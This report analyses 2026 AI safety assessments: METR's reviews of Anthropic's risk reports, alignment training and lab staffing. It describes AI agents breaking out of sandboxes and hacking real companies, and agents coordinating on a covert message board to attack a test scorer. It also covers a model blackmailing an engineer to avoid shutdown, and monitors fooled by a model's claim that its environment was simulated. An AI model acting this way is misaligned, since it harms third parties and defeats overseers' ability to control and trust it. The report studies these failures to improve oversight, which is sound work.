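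The misalignment argument consists of eight numbered claims. Anthropic begins with capability, arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they conceal. It then separates misalignment it knows about, where it expects little harm, from kinds it may have missed. A model might be misaligned only in certain contexts, or it might be misaligned pervasively, across most of what it does. Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely and gives four reasons:

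- Its experience with earlier models suggests that the problem is unlikely.
- Its experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training that these particular models received makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The company's alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

The four reasons together justify more confidence than any one alone, provided they would not all fail at once. A model that recognized tests and behaved well in them would weaken at least two of them, because testers would have misjudged the current model and perhaps its predecessors. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

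These reasons matter because the later claims offer less protection. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in some contexts. It says they are only "somewhat likely" to do so for unknown pervasive misalignment, so the lab would be relying on its weakest defense if the alignment assessment missed it.

### METR's October review

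Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions after the company saw their draft.

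Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in only the private version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

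A model that wanted to do harm but lacked the skill would be safe for now, but a more skillful successor with the same goals would not be, even though its alignment assessment might look the same. The verdict therefore won't stay valid for long. METR had already failed to find an upper bound for Mythos 5 in June, so the part of the argument that most reassured the reviewers is also becoming harder to verify.

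Anthropic could fairly answer that "confidently ruling out" is a very demanding standard. The company claimed that the risk was low, and the reviewers agreed. But that conclusion was about July's models, and a lab also needs a method for detecting when the risk is no longer low.

### METR's November review

A different danger is that AI may speed up AI research so much that capabilities advance faster than the safety work meant to contain them. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the threshold that Anthropic's framework sets for this. The company crosses it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI.

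In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it gave a central estimate of the speedup just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's own leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

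METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July 15 models was low, but also finds it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold by then. Both can be true because an early warning is meant to leave time before the danger arrives. A lab loses some of that time if it cannot tell whether its models have crossed the threshold.

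METR had much better access than in October. Between August 12 and October 29 it saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training measurements, and it interviewed researchers. It did not ask for or receive access to the models themselves. METR judged, partly from a composite of many benchmarks, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. In its main analysis, scores on that composite had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

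The range is too wide to tell whether Anthropic is above or below a threshold of two. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and put AI's share of the acceleration at roughly 80% by October, which it described as a subjective estimate. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but this does not measure how quickly the company produces better models.

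Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the public version and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Readers can't check who is right because of Anthropic's redactions. According to METR, the company explained that the missing details could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

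### Whether assessment is improving

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk arguments five times since October 2025, so it is possible to compare the two sides' positions over a year.

| Review | Subject | Anthropic's rating | What METR could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible | Unredacted drafts and other internal material |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Unredacted report and other private evidence |
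| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | Very low | Report and other private material |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Low | Internal version of the report only |
| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Low | Private report, scores of unreleased models, training data, interviews |

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that might later apply to the company, and published an internal review alongside METR's. The report claimed that two models posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, which is a modest claim by current standards. METR agreed with it in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

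By March, models' awareness of being tested had become a problem. METR's (2026) main disagreement about Opus 4.6 was over how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, since the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the assessment. The same doubt recurs throughout the October review, by which time the models were more capable and the consequences of a mistake were larger.

The May review found more basic faults. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) criticized the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own evaluations and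 a lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field.

The November assessment was a clear improvement on that. It relied on months of access and a statistical analysis with stated error ranges instead of a small staff survey, and METR could disclose where redactions affected its findings. Outsiders therefore understand Anthropic's situation better than they did a year ago, but the models are no easier to clear because they have improved too. METR still agrees with Anthropic's ratings each time, though the ratings have gone up and the reasons for agreeing have become less reassuring.

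### What could replace the failing tests

A lab can assume that a model has a dangerous capability and apply safeguards without waiting for tests to prove it. Anthropic did this for biological weapons in May 2025, when it released a model with stronger protections before establishing that the model needed them. This spares a team from building ever-harder tests, and it is probably the best answer to test saturation where a good safeguard exists.

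The lab then has to be sure that the safeguard is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters that should have blocked help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic. Anthropic did not notice for 11 months, and it retroactively raised its rating of that risk. A capability test would not have prevented this, but a lab that stops testing capability depends more on such filters.

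Assuming the worst is also harder for some dangers than for others. A lab can filter out questions about pathogens, though this hinders legitimate biologists. A lab that uses a model for AI research can't filter that research out. If the worry is that the model itself is misaligned, the lab has to design safeguards against something that works inside its own systems.

Direct observation could supply some of the evidence that tests used to provide. METR's November assessment is an early example, and some people want to go further by embedding evaluators in labs with access like an employee's. Embedded evaluators can also test safeguards. METR's *Updates* records that a staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026, and that evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.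 METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) assessed the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month. An assessment of a whole company can cover models that are never released, which a test tied to a release date would miss.

Records of real incidents avoid the problem of staged scenarios because the model is doing actual work, but searches of those records can miss incidents. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests and found three of its four break-ins. It had missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, and discovered the omission only while gathering material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further case of similar severity. The larger search covered far more behavior than any evaluation could stage, but it would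 catch only misconduct that leaves a recognizable trace, and only after it has happened.

Publishing risk reports is itself progress. METR lists no reviews of labs' risk reports in 2024, and its first is from October 2025. Anthropic now sets out its claims in numbered steps, names the weak ones and lets critics publish their objections. Other labs have received less public criticism, but their models may be no safer.

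These documents are published late, though. Anthropic's August report covers models up to July 15, and METR's review of the automated research section appeared on November 5. At METR's estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time, models' time horizons would have doubled between those dates.

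## Whether alignment training and safeguards are falling behind

Once a safety team has found a danger, it can train the model to behave better or put safeguards around it. People who say that this work is falling behind may mean any of three things:

- Known methods stop working on stronger models.
- The methods work, but labs do not apply them widely or quickly enough.
- The methods work, but nobody can confirm that they have worked on a particular model.

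Each problem needs a different remedy. If methods fail on stronger models, a lab needs new research, and hiring more people to apply the old methods won't help. If it applies good methods too late, it needs more staff and computing power, or managers willing to wait. If it can't tell whether its methods worked, it needs better measurements, because a safe model and an unsafe one may look the same. A training study from May 2026 and a series of break-ins that summer provide evidence on all three problems.

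### What better alignment training achieved

In 2025, Anthropic published tests that put AI models in fictional ethical dilemmas. Models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Anthropic's Claude 4 models behaved this way and how to prevent it.

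Researchers attribute the misbehavior mostly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, but the tests had the model act on its own with software tools. The researchers think that in this unfamiliar setting the model reverted to what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one experiment consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

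Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations like those in the test cut its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them cut it to about 1%.

Another dataset worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In these examples, a person faces the dilemma and asks for advice, and the model answers in line with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Although the model only gives advice in the examples, training on them changed how it acted when it had tools and faced a dilemma of its own. It also improved the model's results on a separate automated audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misbehavior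 rate was 19%.

Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, also carried over, reducing the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also used documents of this kind to reduce misbehavior in such dilemmas. It found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave.

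Training directly on the dilemmas mainly improved the test score and did not reduce misbehavior on the separate audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call direct training risky because it removes the warning sign but leaves much of the problem.

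The study shows that alignment training can carry over from one kind of situation to another, but not that the same methods will work on much stronger models. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and mid-sized models. The company has applied the techniques to every production model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but the researchers say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. They also do not believe that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its practice tasks rewarded cheating. Others at the company are less encouraged. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

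Claude 4's failure also suggests that more capable models need more safety work. Conversational training was enough while people mostly used the models for conversation, but not once the models began to act as agents. Labs are now rapidly adding new kinds of practice tasks to make models more capable, and each new kind may require matching safety training.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It ran copies of them as agents, which carry out tasks with tools, inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. OpenAI had not given many of these agents internet access or a way to contact each other. On May 12, one agent left a note for others in a software service they all used. Two weeks later, another agent reached the internet.

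An internal team noticed both kinds of behavior in late May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the next stage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. By July 4, the agents were using the service so heavily that it stopped working. Security staff fixed the known flaws and rebuilt the service, incidentally erasing the messages. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

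That day OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the ExploitGym cybersecurity test. Some of its tasks may have no legitimate solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, and some attacked Hugging Face.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They expected it to check whether they had solved their tasks honestly, but it didn't, so the attack did nothing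 for their scores.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but joined anyway. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part. A few refused. Platformer reports that a search of the records found only three to six examples of agents briefly considering whether to alert a human.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On July 19 an OpenAI security alert flagged suspicious activity in the company's own systems, and investigators connected it to Hugging Face the next day. They made the connection nine days after the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and about eight weeks after an OpenAI team saw the first warning signs.

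The models misbehaved, and the protections around them also failed. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in software connected to it. The company had monitors that read models' reasoning but was not running them on these evaluations. When staff did see a warning, it did not reach the people who needed it.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using lessons from the incident. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

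A reduction of that size matters because a single agent started the main message board. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would do this, independently of the others. If a lab launches 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does it is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 86%

A hundredfold reduction in the rate would lower the chance to about 2%. But at the original rate, a safety team that had tested 1,000 separate agents beforehand would have had only about a 10% chance of seeing the behavior even once. These rates are illustrative, but they show how testing single agents can miss behavior that is almost certain to occur in a large group.

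The outside investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. The investigators caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their scope did not include how the behavior arose in training.

### The cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta

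OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to start searching its own records on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and found three break-ins the next day. A fourth came to light in August. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

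| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that its targets were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems after its intended target became unreachable | Mostly treated them as part of the exercise, but tried to abandon the task eight times |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs | Recognized that the company was real but assumed that it was a permitted target |
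| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's systems | Maintained that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Isolation failed in a much simpler way than at OpenAI, since the models did not have to break out of anything. Detection was also slower. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the first three cases to April, about three months before the company found it. The Opus 4.6 case dated from January, so it went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic reached two of the first three victims before it published, and neither had detected the intrusion. After learning of the three cases, Anthropic took three days to notify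 its partner and begin contacting the victims.

In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had reason to think that everything they could reach was simulated. It revised that view after further experiments, in which researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to judge the systems real. The internal model may also have stopped by chance, since it usually continued when researchers reran it. METR has agreed to investigate the four cases independently.

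Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions on the live internet in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration mistake cannot explain that case.

Google and Meta had cases too. In August, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta had confirmed a break-in. In September, the Indian Express reported Google's case in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. With four companies affected, it is hard to attribute the problem to one lab's training methods or one careless security team.

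### Methods that labs did not apply in time

The incidents provide the most evidence that labs apply working methods too late. OpenAI's unused monitors are one example, and Anthropic made a similar mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes months of work on securing its systems and monitoring its agents, and concedes that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Staff monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterward.

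By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing practice tasks for reinforcement learning faster than it could check them. Some tasks rewarded cheating, and others were impossible to complete honestly. Automated checks flagged many of these, but a person had to judge each one, and problems accumulated faster than staff could fix them. In April the company froze all changes to its practice tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

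To test the effect of not checking practice tasks, researchers deliberately trained a Claude model on 80 flawed ones. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, the model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the production models Anthropic tested did. This is good evidence that checking practice tasks prevents serious misbehavior, so falling behind on this fairly routine work can make a model more dangerous.

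Some omissions have causes other than a lack of capacity. Anthropic's safety team had built early versions of training tasks that teach a model to accept failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle. The company trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released it. There was also weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy, though the company no longer believes they did. It now calls leaving them out a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 more misaligned.

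### Improvements that are hard to confirm

Anthropic compared the two versions of Mythos 5 before choosing which to release. The released version did slightly worse on its alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. After the incidents, researchers built a test of how far a model twists evidence to justify its preferred action, scored from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version trained with a wider set of alignment tasks averaged about 2.8. Anthropic might have chosen differently if it had been able to measure this earlier, so poor measurement can lead a lab to leave out a method that works.

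Newer models do better on tests modeled on the incidents. In a simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In other tasks that required probing or breaking out of a sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never did.

These results count against the claim that known methods stop working on stronger models, because Mythos 5.1 is more capable than the older models and behaves better than most of them. But the newer models took severely harmful actions only when they wrote, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic cannot tell how they would behave if they reached the real internet again. Anthropic is also cautious about the exact percentages because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior.

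It is also hard to confirm that safeguards work. Anthropic checked whether the monitors it uses to review records afterward would have caught its own incidents. The main monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated. When researchers hid the model's reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about half of the actions. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably, but Anthropic built them after it knew what to look for. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

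Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real. It has since added such tests but expects that other gaps remain. Such gaps help explain why Jurkovic and colleagues judged the risk low based more on the July models' limited abilities than on training or safeguards.

### What the incidents prove

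In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a more capable group of agents with misalignment similar to that in the Hugging Face attack could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and gives this as one of two reasons for slowing development.

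The attack supports much of this. Hundreds of agents joined it against their own stated judgment, and very few considered telling anyone. OpenAI also found that cheating became more complex as its models improved. Misalignment grew alongside capability in one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, where attempts to probe restricted systems became more frequent and training then reinforced them.

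But the argument depends on misalignment and safeguards staying roughly as they were in July. Newer Claude models appear to behave better, and OpenAI's agents were running without protections that its customers' agents have. A stronger group of agents would be much less dangerous if a monitor stopped it on the first day. Amodei's warning is most convincing if labs keep making the same mistakes. They might, since several labs made similar ones in the same few months.

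Many security specialists see a more ordinary failure. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the OpenAI case was mainly about containment and that long-established security principles still determine the outcome. This explanation fits Anthropic's four cases well, because closing the internet connection would have prevented all of them. It fits the OpenAI case less well, because the agents got past a sandbox the company had tested. It also does not explain why Mythos 5 misbehaved when the UK institute intentionally gave it internet access. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

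In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) agree with security specialists that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that these are primarily security incidents. They think known methods of AI control (security for AI agents) would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they also think stronger agents will require better control methods, so they agree with the AI safety community that new research and policy are urgent.

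They disagree with that community on two points. They do not consider an agent that escapes control inherently catastrophic, and would rather identify particular dangers and build defenses against each. They consider cyberattacks an urgent danger because agents can carry them out on their own. They also expect additional spending on control to achieve more than additional spending on alignment. Besides research, they want usable tools based on existing methods, changes in how companies are run so that staff use them, and clear legal liability for what a company's agents do. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capability, given the right investment and policies.

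The OpenAI case supports them on control, since the company had suitable monitors but had not turned them on. Anthropic's cases also give more reason to invest in alignment. One of its monitors failed because it treated what a misaligned model had written as true, so some control methods depend on the model's reasoning being honest. Alignment training also measurably affected the behavior that caused the trouble. Control and alignment both failed that summer, and a lab that neglected either would be relying heavily on the other.

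Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they gave too little attention to dangers during development and testing. They still think the incidents support their view that dangerous behavior will become visible before it can do serious harm. The agents involved were far from causing a disaster and were bad at hiding what they had done.

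In the cases so far, the behavior became visible partly by luck. Anthropic's earliest break-in went unnoticed in its records for about seven months, and the company started looking only because OpenAI had announced a different one. The agents also had little reason to hide from people. Whenever Wijk and colleagues saw OpenAI's agents discuss falsifying their records, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. Future agents that wanted to deceive the staff reading those records would be harder to catch, and a lab that took seven months to find careless agents could not count on finding deceptive ones in time.

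## The people, time and computing power for safety work

Anthropic might have kept up with its flawed practice tasks in spring 2026 if it had had more reviewers, but it might not have found those reviewers in time. The fourth claim in the argument for triage is that labs generally cannot add safety capacity before the next models arrive.

Capacity has several parts, and the scarcest one sets the limit. For one round of testing, a rough formula is:

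share of tests completed = the smallest of (staff time available / needed), (computing power available / needed) and (days with the model available / needed)

Suppose a team has all the staff it needs, 80% of the computing power and 40% of the days. It will finish about 40% of the tests, and hiring won't change that. Doubling the days would raise the share to 80%, and computing power would then become the limit. Teams can partly substitute one input for another, for example by running more tests at once, but a well-funded team can still be badly short of time.

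### Staffing at the labs

Much of what outsiders know about staffing comes from people who have left. By August 2024, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Fortune (2024). The Decoder names seven people who had left since November 2023, including two whom OpenAI dismissed over alleged leaks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was "fairly close" to artificial general intelligence but not ready to handle it. He suspected that other departing colleagues agreed, and described a chilling effect on staff who tried to publish research about the risks.

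Departures are a poor measure of a lab's capacity for safety work because they leave out new hires. They also overstate the loss to the field as a whole, because some of the people who leave join other labs. Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's alignment work, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both went to Anthropic.

The size of a named team can also mislead. OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for catastrophic risks. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that the team's head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role to become an intern on a healthcare team at the company. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved Preparedness and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. A count of Preparedness staff would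 have fallen to zero even if every former member had continued the same work.

Budgets are just as hard to interpret. Alignment training makes a model both safer and a better product, so a lab could count the cost as safety spending or leave it out. For a budget figure to be useful, the lab would need to state which work it includes and how much of the required testing the money paid for.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

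In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, for use over the four years.

OpenAI promised a fixed amount of computing power rather than a permanent share. If its total computing power had tripled each year, the promised amount would have equaled about 7% of the total after one year and 2% after two.

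The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it never received close to the promised amount and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike and Sutskever left that month, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it, moving the remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote, as quoted in Fortune, that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products".

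OpenAI had the chips and used them for other work, so the case doesn't support the claim that labs are unable to give safety teams more resources. The case shows that a public promise gives a safety team little protection when the lab sets no schedule and doesn't regularly report what the team has received.

### Less time with each model

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from several months. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said that some of its dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

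That reply has some merit. If automation makes a test five times as fast, three working weeks of testing fit into three days. But automation mainly speeds up tests that someone has already designed. It helps much less when testers are exploring a new model without knowing what they will find, which the GPT-4 example suggests can take months.

In July 2026, more than a year later, some outside testers described the same pressure to Axios. They said they were getting far less time to test models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often share one connection to the model, and the lab caps how much they can use it.

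Suppose a thorough evaluation needs two billion tokens, the fragments of text in which labs measure model use, and the cap allows a tester five million an hour. The evaluation would then take 400 hours, or nearly 17 days, of continuous running. A tester with one week could complete about 42% of it, no matter how many people worked on it.

Labs set both the launch date and the cap, so they could relieve this shortage faster than any other. But a delayed launch may lose customers to a rival, and heavier testing uses chips that could serve customers or researchers. Relief would help teams near full capacity most, because a little more work causes them much longer delays.

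Some outsiders now have better access to AI labs. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings. The arrangement eases the shortage of time but requires many staff. METR had 35 employees in August, and placing six at each of four labs would take 24 of them.

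### The price of harder tests

Testing also gets more expensive as models improve, partly because larger tests use more computing power. EquiStamp, which evaluates models, was asked to build a harder version of a popular test in which a model must find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Canal would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments, which bid up the price.

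At those prices, a test with 50 unpublished flaws would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, not including the software to run it. The test would also go out of date quickly. If the evaluator reports the flaws so that companies can fix them, later models may learn about them in training. If the evaluator keeps them secret, everyone who uses the affected software remains exposed.

One frontier lab dismissed the problem and told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws, which would save money by using other people's systems as the test. The suggestion looks especially careless because Canal's account appeared about a week after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

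A few million dollars is a large expense for a small evaluator but not for a company that trains frontier models. Computing power can cost as much as an employee. In *METR DFIR Role*, a sharply critical blog post, Ottenheimer (2026) puts the model use in METR's Hugging Face investigation at roughly $400,000, which OpenAI donated. That is about the bottom of the salary range METR was then advertising for a cyberforensics specialist, $402,048 to $578,583.

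### METR's money and METR's hiring

In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked for funding for all three of its main areas of work. By August 14, 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

Beth Barnes, METR's founder, now says the main limit is skilled people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider interview, says METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000 and still could not find enough skilled people. Barnes wanted to make the organization several times larger and said it could raise the money. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said the shortage already limited which questions METR could study, especially about models' internal reasoning, and hoped the field would grow tenfold.

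A quick calculation supports Barnes. Paying all 35 employees the top advertised salary would cost about $17.6 million a year, so the new commitments would cover the payroll for four years. This estimate leaves out computing power, offices and security, but overstates most salaries.

Yet METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes strong interest from candidates and lists researchers from top doctoral programs, an experienced chief operating officer and a nonprofit founder among METR's recruits. Both accounts can be true if METR can find good people at its current pace but not as fast as it wants. By METR's latest estimate, models' time horizons grow tenfold in a year, while an organization that doubles in size every year needs more than three years to grow that much.

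Pay also explains more of the shortage than Barnes's diagnosis might suggest. Chris Painter, METR's president, says its pay is similar to the labs' except that it offers no shares. Anthropic recently had what Newsroom America calls a blockbuster stock market listing, so a researcher who leaves a lab for METR may give up a lot of money. Painter thinks clear regulation or common industry standards would persuade more lab employees to join and let the field expand very quickly.

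Hiring safety researchers from labs or other safety organizations doesn't necessarily increase the total supply. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and was about to join METR. METR's list of technical staff also includes Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation as chief scientist of Redwood Research. Such moves may put people where they are more useful, and outside evaluation badly needs them. But the field gains capacity only if their old employers replace them or they do more in their new jobs.

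METR also avoids money problems partly because the companies it assesses give it large amounts of free model access. It refuses funding from AI companies and donations from frontier lab employees, which protects its independence. But if the companies withdrew the free access, computing power could quickly replace people as METR's main constraint.

### The authority to delay a release

A safety team's findings also need to affect what the company does. Suppose, for illustration, that its tests catch 80% of serious problems and managers act on half of its warnings, so the company deals with 40% of the problems. Better tests that catch 90% would raise this only to 45%, whereas managers who acted on 90% of the original warnings would raise it to 72%. Hiring more testers therefore does little for a company that often ignores their warnings.

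The 2026 break-ins showed two ways authority can fail. At OpenAI, one team's warning did not reach the leaders who needed it. Anthropic released Mythos 5 without the training tasks its safety team had built.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Barnes argued that the period just before release is a poor time to intervene. By then the lab has spent an enormous amount on the model, its researchers want to try it, and someone could already steal it. Barnes would rather have labs decide whether to proceed before training starts, by checking how close existing models are to dangerous thresholds and whether the necessary safeguards will be ready. On this view, a team that can delay only the public launch has too little authority.

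Barnes also argued that delaying a launch can do harm. Releasing a model lets outside experts discover dangers and warn others, and the lab can still withdraw the model unless it has published the weights. If the lab keeps using the model internally, a delay may just leave the public knowing less.

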